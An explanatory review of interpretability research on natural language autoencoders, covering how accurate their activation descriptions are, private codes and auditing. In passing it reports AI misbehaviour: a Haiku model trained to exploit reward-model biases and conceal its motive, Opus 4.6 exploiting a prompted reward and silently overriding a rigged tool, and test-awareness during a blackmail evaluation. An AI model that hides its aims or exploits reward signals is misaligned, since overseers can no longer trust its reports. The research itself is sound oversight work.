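Detail is most useful for units with a narrow subject, which Puri and colleagues think are more common in larger SAEs. In an example from *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia described a feature as web development instructions, but text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all. A new label named the programming language Dart and some of its software components, and text written to fit it activated the feature strongly. This kind of test favours narrow labels, so the new label may still miss some of the feature's activity. But the improvement didn't depend on length, since "Dart programming" is shorter than "web development instructions".

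## When a model describes an activation in full sentences, how much is true?

The general subject is usually right, but most of the details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations with the text the model was reading. The text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of the claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of the claims about finer details such as quotations.

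The usual tests of labels don't apply to an NLA description, because it concerns a single token and there are no further examples to try it on. A reviewer can compare the description with the text, but that doesn't settle the claims that matter most to auditors, which are about what the model was planning or suspecting.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer, the half of an NLA that turns an activation into text, is a full copy of the model under study, prompted to write four or five snippets that describe a vector. A language model converts every token of its prompt into a list of numbers before the first layer. The researchers replace one token's list with the activation they want to describe, so the verbalizer's input doesn't include the text that produced the activation. The verbalizer samples its words partly at random, so a second description of the same activation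 will usually differ from the first.

The reconstructor does the reverse. It is a copy of the original model that stops at the layer the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through in most of the experiments. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Training adjusts both models to bring the estimate closer to the original. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate, the quantity to minimise is

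loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the estimates are no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

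Nothing in either formula requires the description to be true, or even readable.

### The warm start

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because its earlier training never put an activation from a later layer in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, training both models on examples. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

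The prompt for these summaries asks Claude to name the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The last feature must describe the end of the text. Claude may include quotations, and the prompt tells it to "be specific and precise". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because Claude has to imagine what another model is thinking about. They accept that this introduces unknown biases.

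One of the texts describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off partway through the title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. Claude's summary gives the date of the arrests, quotes two section headings and notes that the title appeared twice before. Claude could include these details because it had the text, but the verbalizer has to imitate such summaries from a single activation, which may not contain the date or the headings. This probably teaches it to supply specific details whether or not the activation contains them.

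The prompt also seems to determine the form of the descriptions. *Some observations about NLA explanations* looks at an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 12B. The NLA's warm start asked for two or three features, and almost all the descriptions the author read had the same three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the context with a comment, and an account of the final token. For chat sessions, 80% of the descriptions began with "Structured". An activation with little of interest presumably gets about as many sentences as one with a lot.

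### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

The main stage of training uses reinforcement learning instead of Claude's summaries. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a higher reward. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the error is smaller. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to make better estimates from these descriptions.

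Two models trained together like this could develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even though FVE was rising. To keep the text readable, the researchers also subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = β × average of log(p ÷ p₀)

Here p is the probability the verbalizer now gives to a description it has written, p₀ is the probability it would have given to the same description just after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the verbalizer hasn't changed since the warm start, and it grows as the verbalizer writes text it would have been unlikely to write at that point.

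Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the descriptions' fluent English to the warm start and the penalty, not the reconstruction goal. Neither favours true statements. A false sentence in the style of Claude's summaries can be as probable as a true one, and it then receives the same penalty.

The finished NLAs for three Claude models had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meaning.

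### Themes, names and details

To find out how often the descriptions were wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text similar to a model's training data. They then used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract the checkable claims from each description, sort them by specificity, and judge whether each one was accurate and whether it was related to the text.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
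|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

In one case, the NLA described a context about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is a real work, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the context didn't mention it. Most of the false claims were, like this one, at least loosely related to the text, so a reader who had only the description would have no obvious reason to doubt them.

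At these rates, a detailed description contains more false claims than true ones. Suppose it makes two claims about theme, two about named entities and four about details. On average, 2.8 of the eight will be true. Deleting all but the theme claims would remove about 1.5 true claims and 4.5 false ones.

The percentages are approximate because Haiku 4.5 sometimes put claims in the wrong category. They also measure agreement with the text, which can differ from agreement with the activation. The description of the carrot couplet was right about "rabbit", although no rabbit had yet appeared in the text. Similarly, the model might have associated the Korean records it was reading about with the Joseon annals, in which case the claim would be false about the text but would still reflect something in the activation. The white jacket is harder to explain this way.

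### The same pattern in open models

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to split the descriptions into claims and check each against the source text.

| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
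|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

For the last column, the judge read only the description and had to pick the words that came next in the original text. It was nearly always right, even though most of the description's claims were unsupported.

In one example from a Qwen NLA, the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the text is giving someone's real name, but it proposes Kristopher Ellis, then a last name of "Scott Gellell", then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could easily use this description to choose the right continuation without learning the name. Two of the invented names end much like the real one, so the activation may have contained part of the spelling and the verbalizer may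 have made up the rest.

The figures for open models aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the judges, the texts and the mix of claims differed. But both studies found that the descriptions were informative overall, even though most of their details were wrong.

### Three signs that a claim may be true

A reviewer who can't check a claim directly might look at whether it recurs in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This may be partly because the theme of a text rarely changes from one token to the next, and claims about theme are more accurate anyway. Repetition may be less helpful for judging whether a particular name is right.

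A claim that doesn't recur may still be true. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA descriptions did not mention this suspicion even at tokens next to that passage.

Another approach is to delete a claim from the description and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Results for individual texts were noisy, and the paper calls the reconstructor only a weak verifier of any single claim.

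Some of this noise may come from where a claim appears. For the Gemma NLA in *Some observations about NLA explanations*, deleting the last paragraph increased the error far more than deleting the first two together, so a true claim in an early paragraph could seem unimportant. A repeated claim could seem unimportant too. All five paragraphs about the carrot couplet mention a rabbit, so if one mention were deleted, the reconstructor could still use the others.

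The third sign is agreement with SAE features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement but had trouble measuring it, because NLA claims are often more specific than the features' concepts. A feature for Korean history would support the claim about the text's theme, but it couldn't show whether the text mentioned Jungjong. This check is therefore least useful for names and details, where the descriptions are least accurate. The features also need labels, which may be wrong.

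### Changes during training

During reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude models made false claims about the text at a roughly flat rate, while the quality of their writing declined steadily. Their descriptions did become more informative. For Opus 4.6, for example, a grader who used them to classify the source text was right 83% of the time at the start of this stage and 86% at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage false claims directly, which would be consistent with many of those claims coming from the warm start.

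Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and got a less reassuring result. Unsupported claims and writing defects both became more common as reconstruction improved. Making the reward depend on more than one best estimate of the activation reduced the share of unsupported claims to between 61% and 73%.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. After 500 steps of normal training on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9, rewarding correct, specific claims and penalizing false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

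Penalizing false claims throughout training had made the descriptions vague. One source text announces a university event where the winner gets Cornell gift cards and students of Korean are recognized. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is more accurate but would fit thousands of other events. The 50-step version made the descriptions only slightly vaguer, raising Opus 4.8's vagueness rating from 3.2 to 3.6.

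Even this training didn't directly address claims about the model's thinking, because the scoring instructions told Opus 4.8 to neither reward nor penalise claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method meant to make the descriptions easier to check. The method first reconstructs the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions using only that reconstruction. A reviewer can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. The method recovered the gist of the source up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best existing method, and details up to 9.3 points more often.

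### Claims about the model's thinking

The 64%, 28% and 24% figures don't measure how often an NLA is right when it describes a model as planning a rhyme or suspecting a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their results to claims about the input text, and Šekrst and Geld point out that the deletion experiment also covered only such claims. The evidence for claims about the model's thinking comes from case studies in which researchers worked out what else should be true if a description was right, then checked whether it was.

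In the strongest case, Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The user in the Russian conversation had mentioned vodka, an obvious explanation for the switch, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found the faulty training data, which was evidence that didn't depend on the NLA.

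In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA descriptions, it had already calculated 491 and was using that instead of the tool's answer. Tracing how SAE features influenced the output also indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

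Steering is a more direct test. For the carrot couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's activation at the line break. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. However, the edit may just have made those words more likely in general.

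A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction, even though the edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may simply have responded to the edit as it would to a prompt saying the same thing. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through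 the public version of the model.

The audit result is the best evidence that NLAs are useful in practice. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. It had learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered this motive. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

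Most of the audits still failed, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditors found. The result is also weaker evidence about faithfulness than about usefulness. The researchers built the NLA from the altered Haiku model, so the verbalizer had also learned about the invented study. It could have mentioned reward-model biases from its own knowledge instead of reading them from the activation, and an auditor would benefit either way.

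Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can contain true information that a model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was worse at identifying writers' native languages from their English essays than from only NLA descriptions of its own activations. They found the same for the age of blog authors and the period in which books were written, with almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

Claims about causes have done worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests such claims by editing prompts and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. In one investigation, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often the model made this error. The study counts a claim about an edit as true if the frequency of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed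 by at most 15. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs and several similar methods did not help predict these results beyond what the transcript already showed.

### The advice to read for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes instead of relying on individual claims. They give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs over several tokens, and they try to confirm important findings by another method. The accuracy figures support reading for themes, at least for claims about the text.

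Šekrst and Geld argue that the last part is hardest to follow when it matters most. Researchers can confirm claims about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data. But auditors also want to detect hidden aims and unspoken suspicions, and for a production model there is no record of these to check the descriptions against. For example, measured evaluation awareness dropped when prompts became more realistic, but it would also have dropped if the activation represented only that the prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark.

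This objection is weaker for claims with consequences outside the model. For example, the claim about the Russian-speaking user suggested a specific fault that the researchers could look for in the training data.

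## Can a false description pass the reconstruction test?

A false description can pass the test, at least for a small model. In a 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) whose claims were almost all false. It explained 68% of the variance in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, compared with 70% for an NLA trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text the model was reading. Only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

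### The Carthage experiments

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start, in which it learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking as it reads. They used Anthropic's code and varied the guesses. Their control, which used ordinary guesses, reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70. Anthropic had reached 0.75 with five times as many documents.

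In the first experiment, the researchers ended each of Claude's descriptions with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line associated with the Roman senator Cato the Elder. They chose it because it is almost certainly false of Qwen. If the sentence had survived training, anyone who controlled the warm start could have made a model falsely appear to hold an ideology.

After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared. Zhang and Turner attribute this to the 150-token limit. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor distinguish between activations, so the verbalizer gets more reward by using those tokens for something that varies. The penalty for departing from the warm-start style should have favoured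 keeping the sentence, but the reward evidently outweighed it.

They then made the addition harder to remove by asking Claude to weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions. One description compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9% of the NLA's descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end of training there were two mentions in 1,000 descriptions. Neither was affectionate, and one was about Carthage College.

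A length limit combined with a reconstruction reward can therefore remove useless padding, which most scores for ordinary labels ignore. But the Carthage material was an easy case because it had nothing to do with the text. Training doesn't reduce writing defects in general. Lek and colleagues counted filler, repetition, and unclear or contradictory statements, among other defects, in the descriptions from their own NLAs for three open models. During reinforcement learning, the count rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description.

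### Starting from false descriptions

In the next experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the features of a text that mattered most for predicting what came next, and then to write related but entirely false statements instead. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the advertisement required participants to bring silk, glue, scissors and plastic. But it correctly gave the text's last word as "wheat", and it nearly always got the ending right across texts, despite its instructions.

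| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the whole NLA after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The first row appears to measure how well the reconstructor did with Claude's own descriptions, so it isn't directly comparable with the second. Still, the reconstructor clearly started out much worse with the false descriptions, and reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the difference without making the descriptions much more truthful.

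The ordinary NLA lost almost two-thirds of its plausibility during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues saw a similar trend in open models. They combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which had a correlation with FVE of between 0.78 and 0.96 over training. Both quantities changed during training, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims.

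One test text recommends an exercise to do after a set on a squat machine and cuts off at "exer", partway through the word "exercise". The ordinary NLA described the text as marketing for exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people. The NLA with the false warm start described it as a book about exercise for rehabilitation. Both got the general subject and the final "exer" right but most of the details wrong. Zhang and Claude Opus 4.8 both said they would pick the ordinary description if they had to choose.

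Opus 4.8 produced the plausibility figures by splitting the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scoring each from 0 to 1. It was told to give partial credit generously and to skip claims it couldn't check. The 7.6% is therefore an average score for checkable claims, and another judge might have given a different figure. Lek and colleagues found a similar result for Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, with 7.4% of claims supported by the text, but the figure was 16.3% for a Qwen NLA they trained themselves.

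Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so these percentages may not apply to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, but its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either of Zhang and Turner's NLAs. A higher FVE therefore doesn't reliably mean that an NLA is more truthful, at least when comparing NLAs that describe different models.

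### How false text carries information

Lek and colleagues give a formula that helps explain these results. They scale every activation and every estimate to a length of 1. For a description z, the smallest average error that any reconstructor could achieve is

smallest error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes z, and ‖μ(z)‖ is the length of that average. If the verbalizer writes z only for activations that are nearly identical, the average has a length close to 1 and the error is close to 0. If it writes z for activations pointing in all directions, they cancel out, and the error is close to 2.

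The formula doesn't depend on whether z is true. Suppose a verbalizer described every recipe as a contract and every contract as a recipe. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the two could reconstruct as well as a truthful pair. The warm start and the style penalty make such a blatant swap unlikely, but they don't prevent the verbalizer from giving the wrong name or inventing a quotation.

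Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why their false descriptions worked. One is that a few true words may be enough for reconstruction. Claude still quoted the end of each text correctly, and the NLA learned to do the same in its final paragraph. In the Gemma NLA, that paragraph had mattered most to reconstruction. They therefore trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 after 780 steps for the full descriptions.

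The paragraphs about the text's subject and background thus seem to add at most about 0.03. But the verbalizer could have learned to fit information about the subject into its one remaining paragraph, so this run doesn't show that the last few words are enough by themselves.

A quick follow-up experiment dropped Claude's analysis and instead used a warm start in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The verbalizer quoted poorly, and the FVE after the warm start was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA. After reinforcement learning, both reached 0.67. In one of the test texts, a web development company warns a television network that a rival is cheating it. The NLA wrote a passage about someone called Crystal getting help to find a reliable web developer. The general situation was roughly right and the last word was correct, but the details were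 invented.

The other reason is that false claims may vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. If an NLA names the wrong Korean king, the name still indicates that the text is about Korean history. The pattern could also be one that no reader would notice. In research on subliminal learning, a language model with a preference for some animal generated numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Claude's falsehoods about recipes might likewise differ subtly from its falsehoods about contracts. Zhang and Turner did not directly test this second explanation.

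Some evidence for this explanation comes from an independent researcher who trained an NLA for a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B. A language model judged that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions had no support in the text. The researcher replaced all these specifics with others of the same kind, for example changing Bing Maps to Stripe, and left the rest of each description unchanged. FVE fell by an average of 0.219 over 400 descriptions. It fell by only 0.072 when the researcher kept the specifics and rewrote the topic and style instead. With Anthropic's released NLAs, FVE fell by 0.394 and 0.103 respectively. The reconstructor was apparently relying on details that were mostly false. However, the specifics included quotations, and if these contained the last words of the text, part of the fall would support the first explanation instead.

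In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives in descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text and hardly at all on particular facts.

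The two findings are compatible if specifics matter mainly as a group. Changing one Korean name among several leaves the apparent subject intact, but replacing them all with Brazilian names changes it. The 2% is also a lower bound, because the method is not very sensitive. In one check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes with known contents. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code in which the reconstruction depended on false words. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a reconstructor trained separately from that verbalizer. This new reconstructor had not learned what the false words stood for, so the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction dropped from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered.

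Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing, reordering and translating the descriptions. These tests would probably miss a code like this one, because a false name survives all three changes. They are good evidence against a code based on wording or order, but much weaker evidence against one made of false facts. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test for that.

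### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that no reconstruction score could establish that a description is faithful. The score tests what they call sufficiency, or whether the text contains enough information to recover the activation. They give the example of describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news.

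The first clause identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second claims something about what the activation does. If someone deleted that clause, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstructed activation. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to identify him or her without knowing what the suspect did.

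Šekrst and Geld argue that Anthropic's deletion experiment is compatible with this view. True claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, but related false claims also mattered more than unrelated ones. They conclude that the score rewards closeness to the text, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. Zhang and Turner's results fit this reading and go further than the two-clause example. The identifying clause in that example is true, whereas the NLA with the false warm start identified activations using claims about the text that were nearly all false.

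Anthropic's steering experiments are harder to dismiss. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of the carrot couplet led Claude to rhyme with "mouse" or "house", which would not have happened if "rabbit" had been a code word for something unrelated. So the reconstructor seems to map at least some words to directions that match their ordinary meaning, and those directions affect what the model does.

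Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the reconstruction, but answer that a false word that moved it to the same place would have scored just as well. The steering tested the description, and the reconstruction score played no part in that test. Their reply seems right, because steering is a separate experiment. Researchers have carried it out for a handful of claims, and a description can score high without anyone having steered with it.

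The reconstructor began as a copy of a language model, so it can encode the meaning of "mouse" even if the original description was inaccurate. Steering towards "mouse" might therefore work even if the activation had never represented a rabbit. One could check this by making the same kind of edit to a deliberately false description of the same activation. If the model changed its rhyme just as often, the steering result would be evidence about the reconstructor's vocabulary rather than the verbalizer's accuracy.

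### Information beyond the input text

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model under study. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could work out what the text is about and supply the rest from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean information that researchers can get from a model's activations but not by prompting the model.

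Li and colleagues studied two methods that preceded NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a second model and prompts that model to put it into words. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage. Earlier researchers had evaluated both methods on questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues added a baseline model that received the input text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

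| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline, so a good score on these questions doesn't show that a method reads anything except the input. In a second experiment, the researchers trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. The activations evidently contained enough of the input text to answer the questions without anything Llama had added.

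Their third experiment used facts that only the model under study could have learned. The researchers invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the model on their biographies. When the attributes matched what people might guess from the names, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes were made-up words, LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong.

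These failures may be partly due to the activations. In a later version of the experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier directly on the activations, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute. The facts may have been stored in the model but not represented clearly at the layer and tokens in question.

The reverse experiment doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on the made-up facts. A verbalizer that reported only information in the model's activations should have got nothing right. LIT averaged 27% across the six attributes, about the same as the 24% it got when both models were trained on the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing probably accounts for a good part of both figures. Either way, the verbalizer gave answers that the activations could not have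 supplied.

These results came from small models and don't transfer directly to NLAs, which are trained differently. But they make it more plausible that, in Anthropic's audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, the verbalizer drew on its own knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track how informative their NLAs became. Those tests are useful for comparing one NLA with another, but they don't show that an NLA provides anything the text doesn't.

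The best evidence that NLAs can do so is Bazzani and Mossing's native-language test, in which the NLA did beat a text-only baseline.

### A fact-checking reward

If false names reconstruct an activation as well as true ones, rewarding true names should cost little. The researcher who swapped the specifics in the Qwen 3.6-27B descriptions tested this by adding a second term to the reward:

g = (specifics in the description that appear in the source text) ÷ (all specifics in the description)

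Specifics here are mainly names and numbers. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, but only Jake appears in the text, g is 0.5.

During 800 further steps of training, g rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on texts the NLA had not trained on, while FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. When the researcher had ten language models compare descriptions, they preferred those from the newly trained NLA 83.6% of the time. In an earlier comparison of descriptions from before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, they had preferred the later ones 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

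The verbalizer never sees the source text, so it must have got the additional correct names from the activation or guessed them from it. Ordinary training had apparently left some of that information unused. Bazzani and Mossing tried similar accuracy training, but with a language model as the judge instead of a text search.

More than half of the specifics still did not appear in the text, and those that did could be part of false claims. A description that says Jake is dead gets full credit for the name even if the text says he is alive. The verbalizer could also raise g by mentioning fewer specifics or choosing easier ones, such as words from the end of the text. Dingeto saw a similar effect after rewarding a verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged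 its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

Lek and colleagues' more basic objection is that training against the source text would bias descriptions away from what can be read from the activation alone. Descriptions might then summarise the text better without explaining the model any better. The reward can even penalise the most valuable claims. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. If the word "Russian" did not occur in that prompt, a text search would have counted the NLA's most useful clue as an error.

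## Why do detailed labels convince their readers?

People tend to become more confident in an answer when its explanation is longer, even if the extra words don't help them judge whether the answer is right. The best evidence comes from a study of people reading language models' answers, and older psychology experiments suggest why this might happen. None of these experiments used interpretability labels, and how far the results apply to labels depends on what a label's reader can check.

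### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US adults to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers and saw only the question and the model's explanation. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

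In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The model's own confidence is a probability computed from its output, and the participants never saw this probability.

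| Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the confidence stated in each explanation (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and used three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The model chose its answer before it wrote any explanation, so the length could not affect whether the answer was right.

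Readers were more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and more confident after a short one than after the nine-word version. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, were 25 for the first comparison and over 100 for the second. But the long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure in the table, readers scored 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the nine-word ones, with moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

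The long versions also gave more reasons than the short ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers responded to the extra claims or just to the extra words. Some reasons were wrong even when the answer was right. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together, but one of its short explanations wrongly stated that collisions conserve velocity rather than momentum. Many natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions likewise support a correct main point with a false detail.

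Readers were most confident when the explanation said "I am sure", less confident when it said "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident again when it said "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, using only the ratings they had already collected in which the two matched, for example where a reader had seen "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with the default explanations, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

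The benefit is an estimate because nobody had used a system that always matched its wording in this way. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, the matching didn't make those answers more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

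The method also needs a confidence measure that is related to accuracy. These models had one, but for NLA descriptions the best candidates, such as how much deleting a claim worsens the reconstruction, only weakly indicate whether an individual claim is true.

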